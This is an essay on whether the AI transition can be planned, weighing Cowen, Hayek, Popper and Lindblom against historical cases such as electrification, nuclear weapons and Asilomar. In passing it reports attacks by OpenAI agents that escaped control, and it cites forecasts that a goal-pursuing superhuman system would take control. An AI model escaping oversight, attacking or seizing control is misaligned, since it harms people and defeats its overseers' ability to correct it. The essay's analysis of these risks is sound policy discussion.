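Mowshowitz accepts this logic. In an example whose numbers he says he doesn't endorse, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75 percent chance if it leaves that to China. If those were the only options, he says, America should perhaps go ahead, but with a heavy heart. Nobody should pretend, he adds, that the 50 percent is close to zero just because it is hard to measure.

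Cowen now needs an estimate of *p* − *q*. His reasons for thinking it small are that stability is ending anyway, that China would carry on developing AI, that governments won't agree, and that AI would help with other dangers. These are all forecasts, but he has said that nobody can forecast the medium term.

Cowen can make some of these predictions without contradicting himself. He allows short-term predictions, and his agnosticism is about the effects of radical technologies. His doubts about cooperation rest instead on how states already behave, so he can reasonably say that China would not stop work next year just because the United States did. But when he says that AI may prolong American leadership and help humanity survive other threats, he is predicting what a radical technology will do over many years. If predicting disaster reflects an "illusion of predictability", so does predicting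 these benefits.

The lack of an "ongoing stasis" also doesn't show that a slower pace is impossible, since a country can develop AI at many speeds between a halt and a plunge. Mowshowitz agreed in 2023 that advances would continue, but said that if everybody had to board the plane eventually, he would want to work on its safety first.

The events of autumn 2026 give each side some support. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that when the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown, China dismissed the call as a "Cold War tactic". That response fits Cowen's pessimism about cooperation well, but a government that rejects one proposal may still accept another.

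But Cowen also assumed that the leading country would want to press on, and some leaders of its laboratories no longer do. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, whom Sloan quotes, believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. He wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Cowen does not seem to have answered these calls directly.

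Cowen's argument holds up only as the claim that a slowdown by the United States alone may achieve little if its rivals carry on. This is a serious point, but it gives no reason to oppose a slowdown that the rivals join.

### The argument in Cowen's earlier work

Cowen had already written about this kind of uncertainty in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). The paper considers an objection to consequentialism, the view that people should judge actions mainly by their results. The objection is that nobody knows the results. A driver who stops at a yellow light slightly delays other drivers, which changes when they conceive their children and so which children are born. One of those children might become another Hitler. If tiny acts can have such large and unpredictable effects, it seems pointless to judge any act by its consequences.

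Cowen thought people could still judge actions by their consequences when the stakes are high enough. He imagined a suicide bomber who is about to set off a nuclear device in Manhattan. Stopping the bomber will also change who is born, and it could lead to something worse in the long run. Cowen argued that people should still stop him, because they know the explosion would kill millions and have no reason to expect a hidden benefit that would make up for it. For anyone unconvinced, Cowen suggested imagining an attack that would devastate the entire world.

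Cowen argued in a 2006 paper that uncertainty matters more when the known difference between two options is small. Someone who thinks Beethoven and Mozart are roughly equal doesn't have to rank Beethoven higher because a new two-minute piano piece by Beethoven turns up. Similarly, a small known benefit may not settle a choice between two policies whose other effects are vast and unclear. Human extinction is as large a difference as there could be, so the paper seems to support paying attention to it however little people know about the other effects.

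Cowen has a partial defence. In the Manhattan case, everyone knows what the bomb will do but not what will happen afterwards. With AI, we don't know whether there is a bomb. But the paper also says that people should try to reduce the probability of an explosion, and that the objection loses force if we have "even a slight idea" about some major consequences. By that standard, a worried person needs only some reason to think that AI makes a catastrophe more likely, not a detailed forecast, and Cowen would have to examine that reason instead of setting it aside. An optimist can use the same standard, because cures for major diseases would also be a major consequence.

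Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) argues that people who can't foresee details should follow the rule of maximising sustainable economic growth. He explained the rule to Rob Wiblin in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*. He compares a healthy economy to Frank Knight's "Crusonia plant", an imaginary plant that keeps growing forever. Small differences in growth become enormous over time. An economy growing 2 percent a year is about seven times as large after a century, while one growing 3 percent is about nineteen times as large. Cowen also holds that the welfare of future people matters as much as ours, so these distant gains count in full.

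The philosopher Agnes Callard objected in *A Strange Argument for the Commonplace* (Cato Unbound, 2019) that benefiting people of the future is like buying a gift, only much harder. A gift-giver at least knows something about the recipient. Cowen thinks wealth suits almost everybody, because people can use it for whatever they value. Someone who believes this could welcome AI without knowing what it will be used for.

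But the book also discusses how to make civilization more stable, and extinction would end growth permanently. If future people count in full, this is a very large loss, and its size depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Cowen told Wiblin that his most likely case was about 10 billion people "lasting for centuries, but not lasting for 50,000 years". With a steady population, extinction today would prevent a hundred times as many future lives if humanity had 50,000 years left rather than 500. His forecast therefore makes extinction look less bad compared with slower growth. It also extends much further ahead than most of the forecasts he criticises.

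### What Cowen says in 2026

*Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a May 2026 speech in which Cowen made more forecasts. He said that AI "will not bring mass unemployment", though it will change most jobs, and that lawyers and consultants will lose status. He expected AI to raise American growth only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, because government, universities, health care and charities make up 40 to 50 percent of the economy and will be slow to adjust. He argued that the extra half point would be enough to make the national debt manageable.

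These forecasts are sensible and well-reasoned, but they cover the medium term, which he had said nobody is good at predicting. He could reply that slow institutions are a familiar pattern and that extinction has no precedent. That distinction is fair, but by drawing it he would give up the claim that no one can foresee these futures. He would then have to argue about which forecasts are well supported, including the frightening ones. His signature on *We Must Act Now* also suggests that he doesn't think all attempts to influence the course of AI are hopeless.

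In August Cowen challenged people who worry about AI to show their beliefs in their investments. The journalist Tom Chivers had said that betting against the market would be a terrible idea because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, and that the bet would be pointless in the unlikely event that AI killed everyone. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that such people should buy puts, which are contracts that let their owner sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date and so gain value when the market falls. He would not accept a list of the shares they own as an answer, because shares tend to earn a normal return even for someone whose views are completely wrong. He suspected that people who won't buy puts don't quite believe what they say.

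Matthew Yglesias answered Cowen in September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias 2026). He reports that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will become extremely powerful and that this carries some risk of extinction. Optimists about AI share the first belief, which is the one that matters to an investor. It is people who think AI is a bubble who ought to bet against the market. Yglesias predicted that this answer would not satisfy Cowen, and he found it "a little embarrassing" that the worried view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

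Yglesias is right about extinction, since the risk of it adds nothing to the value of a put option. Suppose an investor thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a boom, a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that halves share prices but leaves the markets open. A put would pay her only in the last case, so whether she should buy one depends on its price and on how likely she thinks that case is. Cowen's challenge is fair for people who expect a serious crisis before any final catastrophe, since they could insure themselves against the crisis.

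The podcaster Liron Shapira, who thinks that AI may well kill everyone, has argued that current share prices are compatible with his view. In Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, he discusses a valuation that allows for the risk of doom and still puts the price of large American companies at 20 times their expected annual earnings, about where the market is. A simple formula shows how this could happen. If a company pays out everything it earns, its shares are worth roughly

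price ÷ earnings = 1 ÷ (*r* + *h* − *g*),

where *r* is the return that investors require, *g* is the growth of earnings and *h* is the chance each year that everyone dies. With a required return of 8 percent, growth of 3 percent and no risk of extinction, the answer is 20. With growth of 8 percent and a 5 percent annual risk of extinction, the answer is also 20. The level of the stock market can't tell these two worlds apart.

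Interest rates might do better, and Shapira titled one part of the discussion "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me". People who expect to be either dead or very rich in ten years have little reason to save, so interest rates should rise if many investors expect this, though the rise would only show what investors believe.

Timing is also a problem, because puts expire. Someone who fears a disaster at an unknown date has to keep buying new ones and may run out of money before being proved right. A writer at Strange Loop Canon looked for ways to bet on an AI catastrophe, expecting to show that worried people were wrong to say it couldn't be done. He concluded instead that there is very little to bet on when nobody can say what will happen or when. Cowen argued in his 2023 essay that nobody can. If he was right, we should expect few bets even from people who are sincerely afraid.

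## Why planners are said to know too little: Hayek, Popper and Lindblom

Cowen's "inner Hayekian" is named after Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who argued for decades that no government knows enough to run an economy. People who doubt that anyone can plan the AI transition borrow from Hayek, the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, often as though all three had made the same argument. Hayek himself made two arguments, one in 1945 that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, and one in a 1974 lecture that nobody can predict the details of a complex system. Conversable Economist's *Hayek on Decentralized Information in Markets* (2025) describes the first argument as the focus of the 1974 lecture too. The two arguments overlap, but they have different consequences for AI.

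### Scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) said the dispute over economic planning was about who should plan, not whether to plan, since everyone who runs a business does that. One authority could plan for the whole economy, or many people could each plan their own part. He thought the choice depended mainly on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people know.

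Much of what people know about their work is not scientific knowledge. A shipper knows which steamer will leave half empty next week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Officials lose such facts when they compile statistics, because they have to group together things that differ in location and quality. Some of this knowledge is skill that people learn on the job and could hardly write down.

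Prices let people respond to facts they have never learned. Hayek's example was tin. Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises by a fifth. A toymaker who can easily switch to plastic does so, while a solder manufacturer with no good substitute pays more and keeps buying. The tin goes to the firm that would find it harder to replace, although neither firm knows about the mine and no official knows how easily either could switch. A planning office would have to ask every user, and the answers would soon be out of date.

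This is a serious problem for a national retraining programme that picks workers by occupation. The AI exposure scores that Slok compared apply to whole occupations, such as tax preparer. But one tax preparer may spend her day copying figures into forms, while another spends his calming clients under investigation by the tax office. The preparers and their employers know who does which kind of work, but the programme's designers don't.

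Worstall's argument sounds like Hayek's, but Hayek held that shippers and foremen know a great deal that the planner doesn't, while Worstall says everybody is ignorant. If he is right, firms are ignorant too, and his case for leaving the AI transition to them depends on how cheaply they can try things and fail.

Hayek's 1945 argument counts against an authority that directs the details, but not against a rule that applies to everybody and leaves the details to them, such as a rule that whoever causes damage must pay for it. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he had defended government action of this kind, which he called planning for competition. He accepted laws that ban certain poisons or limit working hours, provided the benefits exceed the costs. He also recognised that the price system fails when a factory's smoke harms people who never agreed to it.

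### Patterns without particulars

Hayek's second argument is about the limits of social science. In a 1964 essay and his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, he explained why economists can't predict events as precisely as physicists often can. Hayek thought that averages like those Knight's insurer relied on are not enough to predict what happens in an economy, because the result depends on how particular people are connected as well as on how many there are of each kind.

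Hayek compared an economy to a ball game between well-matched players. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find these things out. A spectator who knows the rules can still tell which game it is and what sorts of moves to expect. He called this a pattern prediction.

Hayek thought the obstacle was collecting the facts. He said computers could easily work out a prediction if anyone had the data. A very capable AI would therefore help a planner less than one might expect, because it would also need to learn what is in the heads of millions of people. It could read more records and question more people than any ministry of Hayek's day, so the difficulty might shrink. But people often don't know what they would do at a new price until they face it.

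Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are real predictions, which evidence can refute. He made one in the lecture when he warned, without giving a date or figure, that substantial unemployment was bound to return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. The AI Futures Project's forecast that employment will fall to 12 percent is the sort of claim he distrusted. Cochrane's forecast that displaced workers will find other jobs has the form he allowed, and so does Mowshowitz's forecast that a system smarter than people and pursuing a goal will end up in control. Hayek's argument gives no reason to accept one of these last two forecasts and dismiss the other as unknowable, so people have to compare the theories behind them.

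Hayek wanted governments to act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than like craftsmen, who shape the result. Gardeners still pull up weeds, so this isn't advice to do nothing.

### Popper on future discoveries

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its course. One of his targets was Marx's prediction that capitalism would give way to socialism. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which has five steps:

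1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of history from which to make such predictions.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Step 2 is the weakest. Popper defended it by saying that nobody can anticipate today what people will know only tomorrow. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true by definition, because anything we already knew would not count as future knowledge. The definition doesn't rule out predicting what people will come to accept.

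The article also mentions people who predicted early in the twentieth century that television would be invented, without knowing how to build a set. They couldn't have described how it would work without inventing it themselves. Popper's defence shows only that we can't know the content of a discovery in advance. To reach step 3, he also needs to show that we can't predict that people will make the discovery or what it will let them do. Researchers may reasonably expect next year's AI model to write better software even though they don't yet know how they will achieve this.

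*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) notes that Popper admitted this defence was not a proof. He said he had a proof elsewhere, which he published in 1982. He claimed to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a "calculating machine", can predict its own future results. If he was right, even a superintelligence could not foretell its own discoveries. But the result does not rule out predicting what others will discover. A chemistry teacher can predict what her pupils will find out this afternoon, and a company with a secret new model may know what its rivals will learn next year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper extended his result to whole societies. These exceptions do not apply to humanity as a whole, because nobody outside it already knows what it will discover.

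Popper also warned against mistaking a trend for a law. A trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, so past gains in AI test scores don't guarantee further gains. He accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. He said he had ruled out historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events.

Popper's argument therefore rules out listing AI's future discoveries or setting any timetable that depends on one. It doesn't rule out preparing for dangers people can already name, such as an AI that helps someone make a pathogen. Smith's point that Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam fits Popper's argument well, but Watt could still have foreseen the danger of a boiler bursting.

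Predictions can also change what people do. McDonough observes that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and repair it. People who warn of an AI disaster hope their warnings will have a similar effect. If companies act on the warnings and the disaster never comes, the forecast will have been wrong but still worth making.

Popper's advice on policy followed from his doubts about foresight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he opposed "utopian" engineers, who remodel a whole society from a blueprint. He preferred "piecemeal" engineers, who change one institution at a time, watch what happens and adjust. An engineer who changed many institutions at once could not tell which change had caused which effect.

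Popper did not think governments should always wait for harm before acting. He thought the main question about political institutions was how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. Constitutions provide such protection before anyone knows who the bad rulers will be.

Piecemeal engineering can be hard to tell from utopian engineering while it is happening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when Popper wrote his main political works, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. People could similarly disagree about whether a treaty that limits AI training remodels society or restricts one activity.

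### Muddling through

To show how officials make decisions, Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an administrator in charge of policy on inflation. In principle, the administrator could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, work out how much of one is worth how much of another, and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of markets. Nobody has the time or knowledge to do this, so in practice he tries to keep prices level, bears a few other goals in mind, and compares a handful of policies that differ slightly from the present one. Kay, King's co-author, describes the method as building out step by step from the current situation.

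Officials who work this way can agree on a step without agreeing on its purpose. In Lindblom's example, American liberals supported old-age insurance to strengthen welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to reduce union demands for private pensions. A union worried about jobs and a general worried about cyberattacks could support the same rule on reporting AI accidents.

They then repeat the process. Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020) quotes Lindblom's view that policy is "made and re-made endlessly" and his claim that small changes avoid serious lasting mistakes. Officials know from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do, and they don't have to predict the results of a big jump. Each step also lets them test their last prediction, and they can often correct a mistake fairly quickly.

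In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) separates Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning from his case for small steps, and finds that the criticism has held up well. Someone can accept the criticism and still doubt that small steps are the remedy. They work only if their effects are small and appear soon enough for officials to learn from them, and if the past resembles the present closely enough to be a guide.

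*Assessing incrementalism* reports that Lindblom also relied on every important interest having a "watchdog" to defend it, because officials who consider only a few goals will neglect others. Workers in a threatened trade may have a union to do this, but people whom AI might harm in twenty years, some of them not yet born, have far less protection.

In a later article, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom answered the charge that his method was too timid by arguing that frequent small steps can change things faster than rare large ones. This is a good defence of incremental policy, but AI could also transform an economy this way, through a series of slightly better models, none of which looks like a large step.

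### Companies that plan on a large scale

In 1945 Hayek compared one central planner with many separate ones. Today a few companies develop the most capable AI, and they commit billions of dollars to data centres before they know what their future models will do. Hayek called monopoly, in which organised industries do the planning, a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, and said that few people like it when they see it.

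The AI companies compete, and a company that guesses wrong loses its investors' money. Still, anyone who thinks ignorance makes planning futile for governments has to explain why these companies can plan. The usual answer is that competition eliminates bad plans. Competition does this well when a bad plan mainly hurts the company that made it.

Prices usually leave out harm to third parties. Suppose a company would earn $20 million by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of doing $5 billion of damage to outsiders. Releasing it is profitable if the company doesn't have to pay for damage, but not if it has to pay in full, because the expected damage is $50 million. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected bill is $10 million and releasing the model is still profitable.

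Liability fits Hayek's argument because it leaves the company to decide how to be careful, using knowledge that no official has. But liability is weaker when the possible damage exceeds what the company can pay. The argument for compulsory insurance, or for a limit on the dangerous act itself, is then better.

AI may also violate Lindblom's condition that small steps have small effects. People could learn from the attacks by OpenAI's escaped agents much as he hoped, but only because the damage was small. Past releases are a poor guide to the next one if the new model can do things no earlier model could.

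AI is also a challenge for people who cite Popper against planning. A general-purpose technology can change schools, offices and armies at the same time. If changing many institutions at once makes it impossible to trace causes, that is so whether or not anyone planned the change. Popper's case for piecemeal reform therefore applies to very rapid development as well as to blueprints. A Hayekian could answer that a school that dislikes AI can stop using it, whereas nobody can opt out of a government's plan. Many uses of AI can be dropped in this way, but a country can't avoid the threat of an enemy's AI weapons by choosing not to use AI itself.

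### Regulators' ignorance and the protection of incumbents

Followers of Hayek can reply that regulators know even less about AI than the companies do. This is often true, but how much it matters depends on the decision being made. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he added that this leaves the problem of choosing them. A government can hire people to test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, which is largely a scientific question. But whether a small clinic should use the model to read X-rays depends on its staff, patients and equipment, which the clinic knows best. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against an agency that approves every use of AI than against tests for a few dangerous abilities.

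The companies' greater knowledge is also of little use if they have no reason to act on it. Each company may know only about its own accidents, and a rule requiring them all to report accidents would bring this scattered knowledge together.

Regulators can still go wrong by choosing a poor measure. Hayek warned in 1974 that social scientists often treat something as important because they can measure it. Limits on the computing power used to train a model are open to this criticism, because computing power is easier to measure than danger. Harmful models could fall below the limit and safe ones above it.

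Controls may also entrench the companies that already lead. If safety tests cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. This is close to Gans's objection to Acemoglu's proposal. Governments could exempt small developers, but they would need to know that small developers can't build anything dangerous. The problem is a good reason to prefer simple general rules to licences that officials grant case by case, but a weaker reason to have no rules, because a few companies already have the most capable AI.

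Hayek's reasoning is also a problem for supporters of a slowdown, who have to estimate the benefits that slowing down would give up (*B* in the comparison used to test Cowen's argument). Many of those benefits would come from people finding uses for AI that no official had imagined, so an official estimate could easily be too low. But unforeseen uses can also do unforeseen harm, and Hayek's arguments don't show whether the benefits or the harms would be larger.

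## Whether the history of major technologies shows that they cannot be planned

Hayek and Popper based the limits of foresight on arguments about knowledge, but many people who doubt that anyone can plan for AI rely on history. The inventors of the steam engine, the radio and the computer had little idea what their inventions would lead to, so it seems that nobody could have planned for those technologies. DBx (2026), in *Quotation of the Day*, quotes a passage about aviation experts who disagreed over whether turboprops or turbojets would power future aircraft, and concludes that "overwhelming skepticism" is the right response to pundits and professors.

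### What makes a technology general-purpose

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; journal version 1995). Such a technology spreads to most parts of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes research in other industries more productive, so people there invent things that depend on it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example of the electric motor, which saved factories some energy but also let manufacturers design better factories.

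The effects of a major technology are hard to foresee because they depend on later inventions, which other people usually make, often in other industries. The laser was of little use to a telephone company in the early 1960s because the glass fibres of the time could not carry calls. Once engineers had improved the fibres, the two inventions together transformed the telephone business. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at a time, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000.

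Suppose a particular use of the laser depends on four later inventions, and a forecaster is 70 percent sure of each. If the four are independent, the chance that all arrive is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. She is more likely to be right if she predicts only that lasers will matter to some large industry, because that could happen in many ways.

### Wrong guesses about the laser, radio and computer

The cable figures come from Nathan Rosenberg's 1996 paper *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, which collects cases of people misjudging inventions that already worked. Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use radio for private messages between two points, and did not think of broadcasting. Howard Aiken, a pioneer of the computer, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's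 billing. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences judged a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4.

Some of the famous stories are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody has found a record of Thomas Watson of IBM saying that the world needed about five computers, though he is often quoted as saying it. Rosenberg relies instead on the historian Paul Ceruzzi, who documents that before 1950 people generally thought a few computers would be enough. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent claims a method of transmitting "vocal or other sounds", though Rosenberg treats its title, "Improvements in Telegraphy", as a sign that Bell didn't recognize what he had invented.

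The laser story is true but incomplete. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, recalled that the patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to apply for a patent because light had never mattered to communications. But Bell did apply in 1958, before anyone had built a working laser, and the patent's title mentions a communications system.

Rosenberg's explanation for these mistakes is sounder than some of the stories about them. New technologies start out crude, and people judge them by their current state. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, filled a huge room and had 18,000 vacuum tubes, any of which could fail. Rosenberg says that someone who expected few buyers for that machine was not far wrong. The mistake was overlooking how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

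The cases do not show how often people guess wrong. The economist Luc Soete, commenting on Rosenberg's paper, suspected that historians notice a technology because its effects surprised people. Soete also pointed out that some research is much more predictable than other research. Chip designers had been following a fairly steady path of miniaturisation, whereas drug researchers worked by trial and error. Some people also guessed right about radio. David Sarnoff, who later ran the broadcasting company RCA, imagined it bringing news and music into every home.

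### How electricity reached the factory

Factory electrification is the best-measured case. The economist Paul David (1990) used it to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the 1980s. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, give horsepower figures for American factories, which yield these shares for electric motors:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower |
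|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1914 | 39% |
| 1919 | 55% |
| 1925 | 73% |
| 1929 | 82% |

Rosenberg writes that 25 percent of American factories used electric power in 1910, but he probably means that electricity supplied 25 percent of factory power, as it did in 1909.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains what factory owners had to change as they moved from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. Owners first used electric motors to turn the same shafts, then gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally gave each machine its own. With a motor on each machine, they could put up light, single-storey buildings and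 place machines in the order of the work.

Many owners waited because their old factories still worked. David and Wright found that manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. They attribute only part of this increase to electricity. Wages had risen sharply after the United States cut off mass immigration from Europe, which gave firms another reason to reorganise.

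The gains were also uneven. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926, found that those that electrified became more productive than those that did not. Average wages rose, but skilled workers gained more and labour's share of income fell.

A planner in 1900 would have had trouble setting dates for electrification. But David reports that farsighted engineers of the time already expected electricity to transform factories, shops and homes. Electrification is therefore good evidence against setting timetables for a new technology, but weak evidence that its general direction can't be foreseen.

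### Rules that didn't need a forecast

A government can make useful rules for a technology even if nobody foresees its effects. Parliament set a standard railway gauge for Britain in 1846 without knowing how railways would change the country. In 1926 Congress had the Commerce Department license pilots and certify aircraft. An inspector can check that an engine is safe without knowing whether turboprops or turbojets will sell better.

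Electricity is a general-purpose technology, and Britain planned a large part of its supply without having to foresee later uses such as home computers. London's suppliers had used ten different frequencies, so equipment made for one district might not work in the next. A law of 1926 created a public board that standardised the frequency and built a national grid within about ten years. Private firms can also coordinate, as the railways of the American South did in 1886, when they moved thousands of miles of track to a common gauge in about two days.

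Congress did not foresee broadcasting when it passed a radio licensing law in 1912, after the *Titanic* sank. It had ships and private messages in mind. When broadcasting grew quickly in the 1920s, courts held that the government could not refuse a licence under that law, and stations interfered with each other's signals. The law failed for broadcasting, but it had put trained operators on ships, and Congress was able to replace it in 1927.

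Opponents of a slowdown can find support in the history of steam. James Watt steered the steam engine's development for a time, although Cochrane believed, and was glad, that nobody had. According to Lipsey's *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory* (2007), Watt thought high-pressure engines were fatally unsafe, and his patent kept others from developing them until 1800. Within two years of the patent's expiry, Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States had built such engines. Lipsey thinks the patent delayed the railway and the iron steamship.

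Watt was right about the danger. One of Trevithick's engines exploded in 1803 and killed several men, and boiler explosions later killed thousands on American steamboats before Congress passed effective inspection laws. But Watt's patent only delayed high-pressure engines without making them safer, and the explosions came afterwards. A slowdown of AI would have the same weakness if nobody used the time to work on safety.

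### Policy when no policy is optimal

*Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, is a long history of these technologies, and Lipsey summarises what it implies for policy. Two people who face only risk, and have the same information and options, will both choose the option with the highest expected value. Under Knightian uncertainty they may reasonably choose differently, and nobody can say at the time who is right. Economists therefore can't calculate the best amount of research or the best policy towards it.

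Lipsey still sees a role for government policy. He writes that "rejecting optimality does not imply rejecting policies", and that officials have to combine theory, evidence and judgement. American governments gave early support to computers, aircraft and the internet, while other public projects failed badly. He thinks this record refutes the slogan that governments can't pick winners, so economists should study the conditions that lead to success. Ang (2026), in *Industrial Policy Under Uncertainty*, likewise asks how governments can steer innovation when they don't know the winners in advance.

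Rosenberg is more wary of large public projects. He thinks governments should support many lines of research rather than commit early to one, as he believes the United States did with nuclear power. This is good advice about which technology to promote, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to limit a dangerous experiment.

*Economic Policy with and without Maximizing Rules*, a later paper from Lipsey's debate with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, argues that when people don't know enough to determine what to do, they should do nothing, because any departure from the status quo can be expected to make things worse. A defender of leaving AI alone could cite this result, but it depends on Ng's assumptions and on a particular definition of knowing too little. It also requires a clear status quo, such as an existing tax that a government can leave unchanged. If a government leaves AI alone,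 companies can still change the status quo.

### Nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear weapons counts against the claim that people can't foresee what a major technology will do. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea more than four years before anybody discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that made a chain reaction possible. He later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

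In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum for the British government. They calculated that a bomb containing five kilograms of a rare form of uranium would explode like several thousand tons of dynamite. They badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb needs, since the Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms. But they foresaw that fallout would kill civilians, that no shelter would protect a large population, and that the best defence would be the threat to retaliate with a similar bomb.

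Foreseeing the bomb did not lead directly to controlling it. In 1939 Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing their work on fission, and a group in Paris refused. Frisch and Peierls recommended building the bomb quickly, because Germany might be doing so. An American proposal for international control failed in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. These events support Cochrane's warning about rivals.

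Governments later managed to partly limit the spread of nuclear weapons, even though nobody knew how the weapons would affect world politics in the long run. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is not the only reason, because American allies also relied on American protection, and enrichment plants are large and hard to hide.

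A bomb is not a general-purpose technology, as a critic may object, but physicists foresaw the main danger of nuclear energy much more clearly than officials foresaw its peaceful uses. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission wrongly predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The physicists' forecast was accurate, though it was the kind of frightening forecast that Cowen distrusts because destruction is so easy to imagine.

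### The Asilomar meeting

Biotechnology is on Lipsey's list of general-purpose technologies, and its inventors paused to consider the dangers. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms.

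About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They matched safety measures to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. Low-risk work could go on in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside. They agreed not to do some experiments at all. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

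The pause in recombinant DNA experiments did little lasting damage to the field. Scientists had bacteria making human insulin by 1978, and the scientists at Asilomar didn't have to predict this to write sensible rules. No epidemic is known to have come from the work, but that may be because the experiments were never very dangerous. James Watson, who signed the letter that proposed the pause, later called the alarm a mistake.

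The researchers at Asilomar also had advantages that AI developers lack. They were few, many of them depended on the same public agency for money, and waiting delayed their work by months but did not cost them billions of dollars. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the new methods. The meeting is evidence that scientists can restrain themselves before any harm occurs, but not that they can restrain a hostile government.

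### What survivors can learn from the record

Lipsey's list has 24 technologies that had arrived by 2007, from the domestication of plants to biotechnology. None of them ended civilisation, and it is tempting to conclude that the next one won't either. Let *p* be the chance that a technology of this kind does so. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 24 turn out safe is

(1 − *p*)²⁴.

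The chance of a clean record is 48 percent if *p* is 3 percent, and 8 percent if *p* is 10 percent. A clean record is evidence against a very high risk, but it is compatible with a 3 percent chance of catastrophe from each technology, which few people would accept for a new aeroplane. The sample may also be smaller than it looks. David and Wright suspect that such lists are too long and that several entries are parts of one deeper breakthrough.

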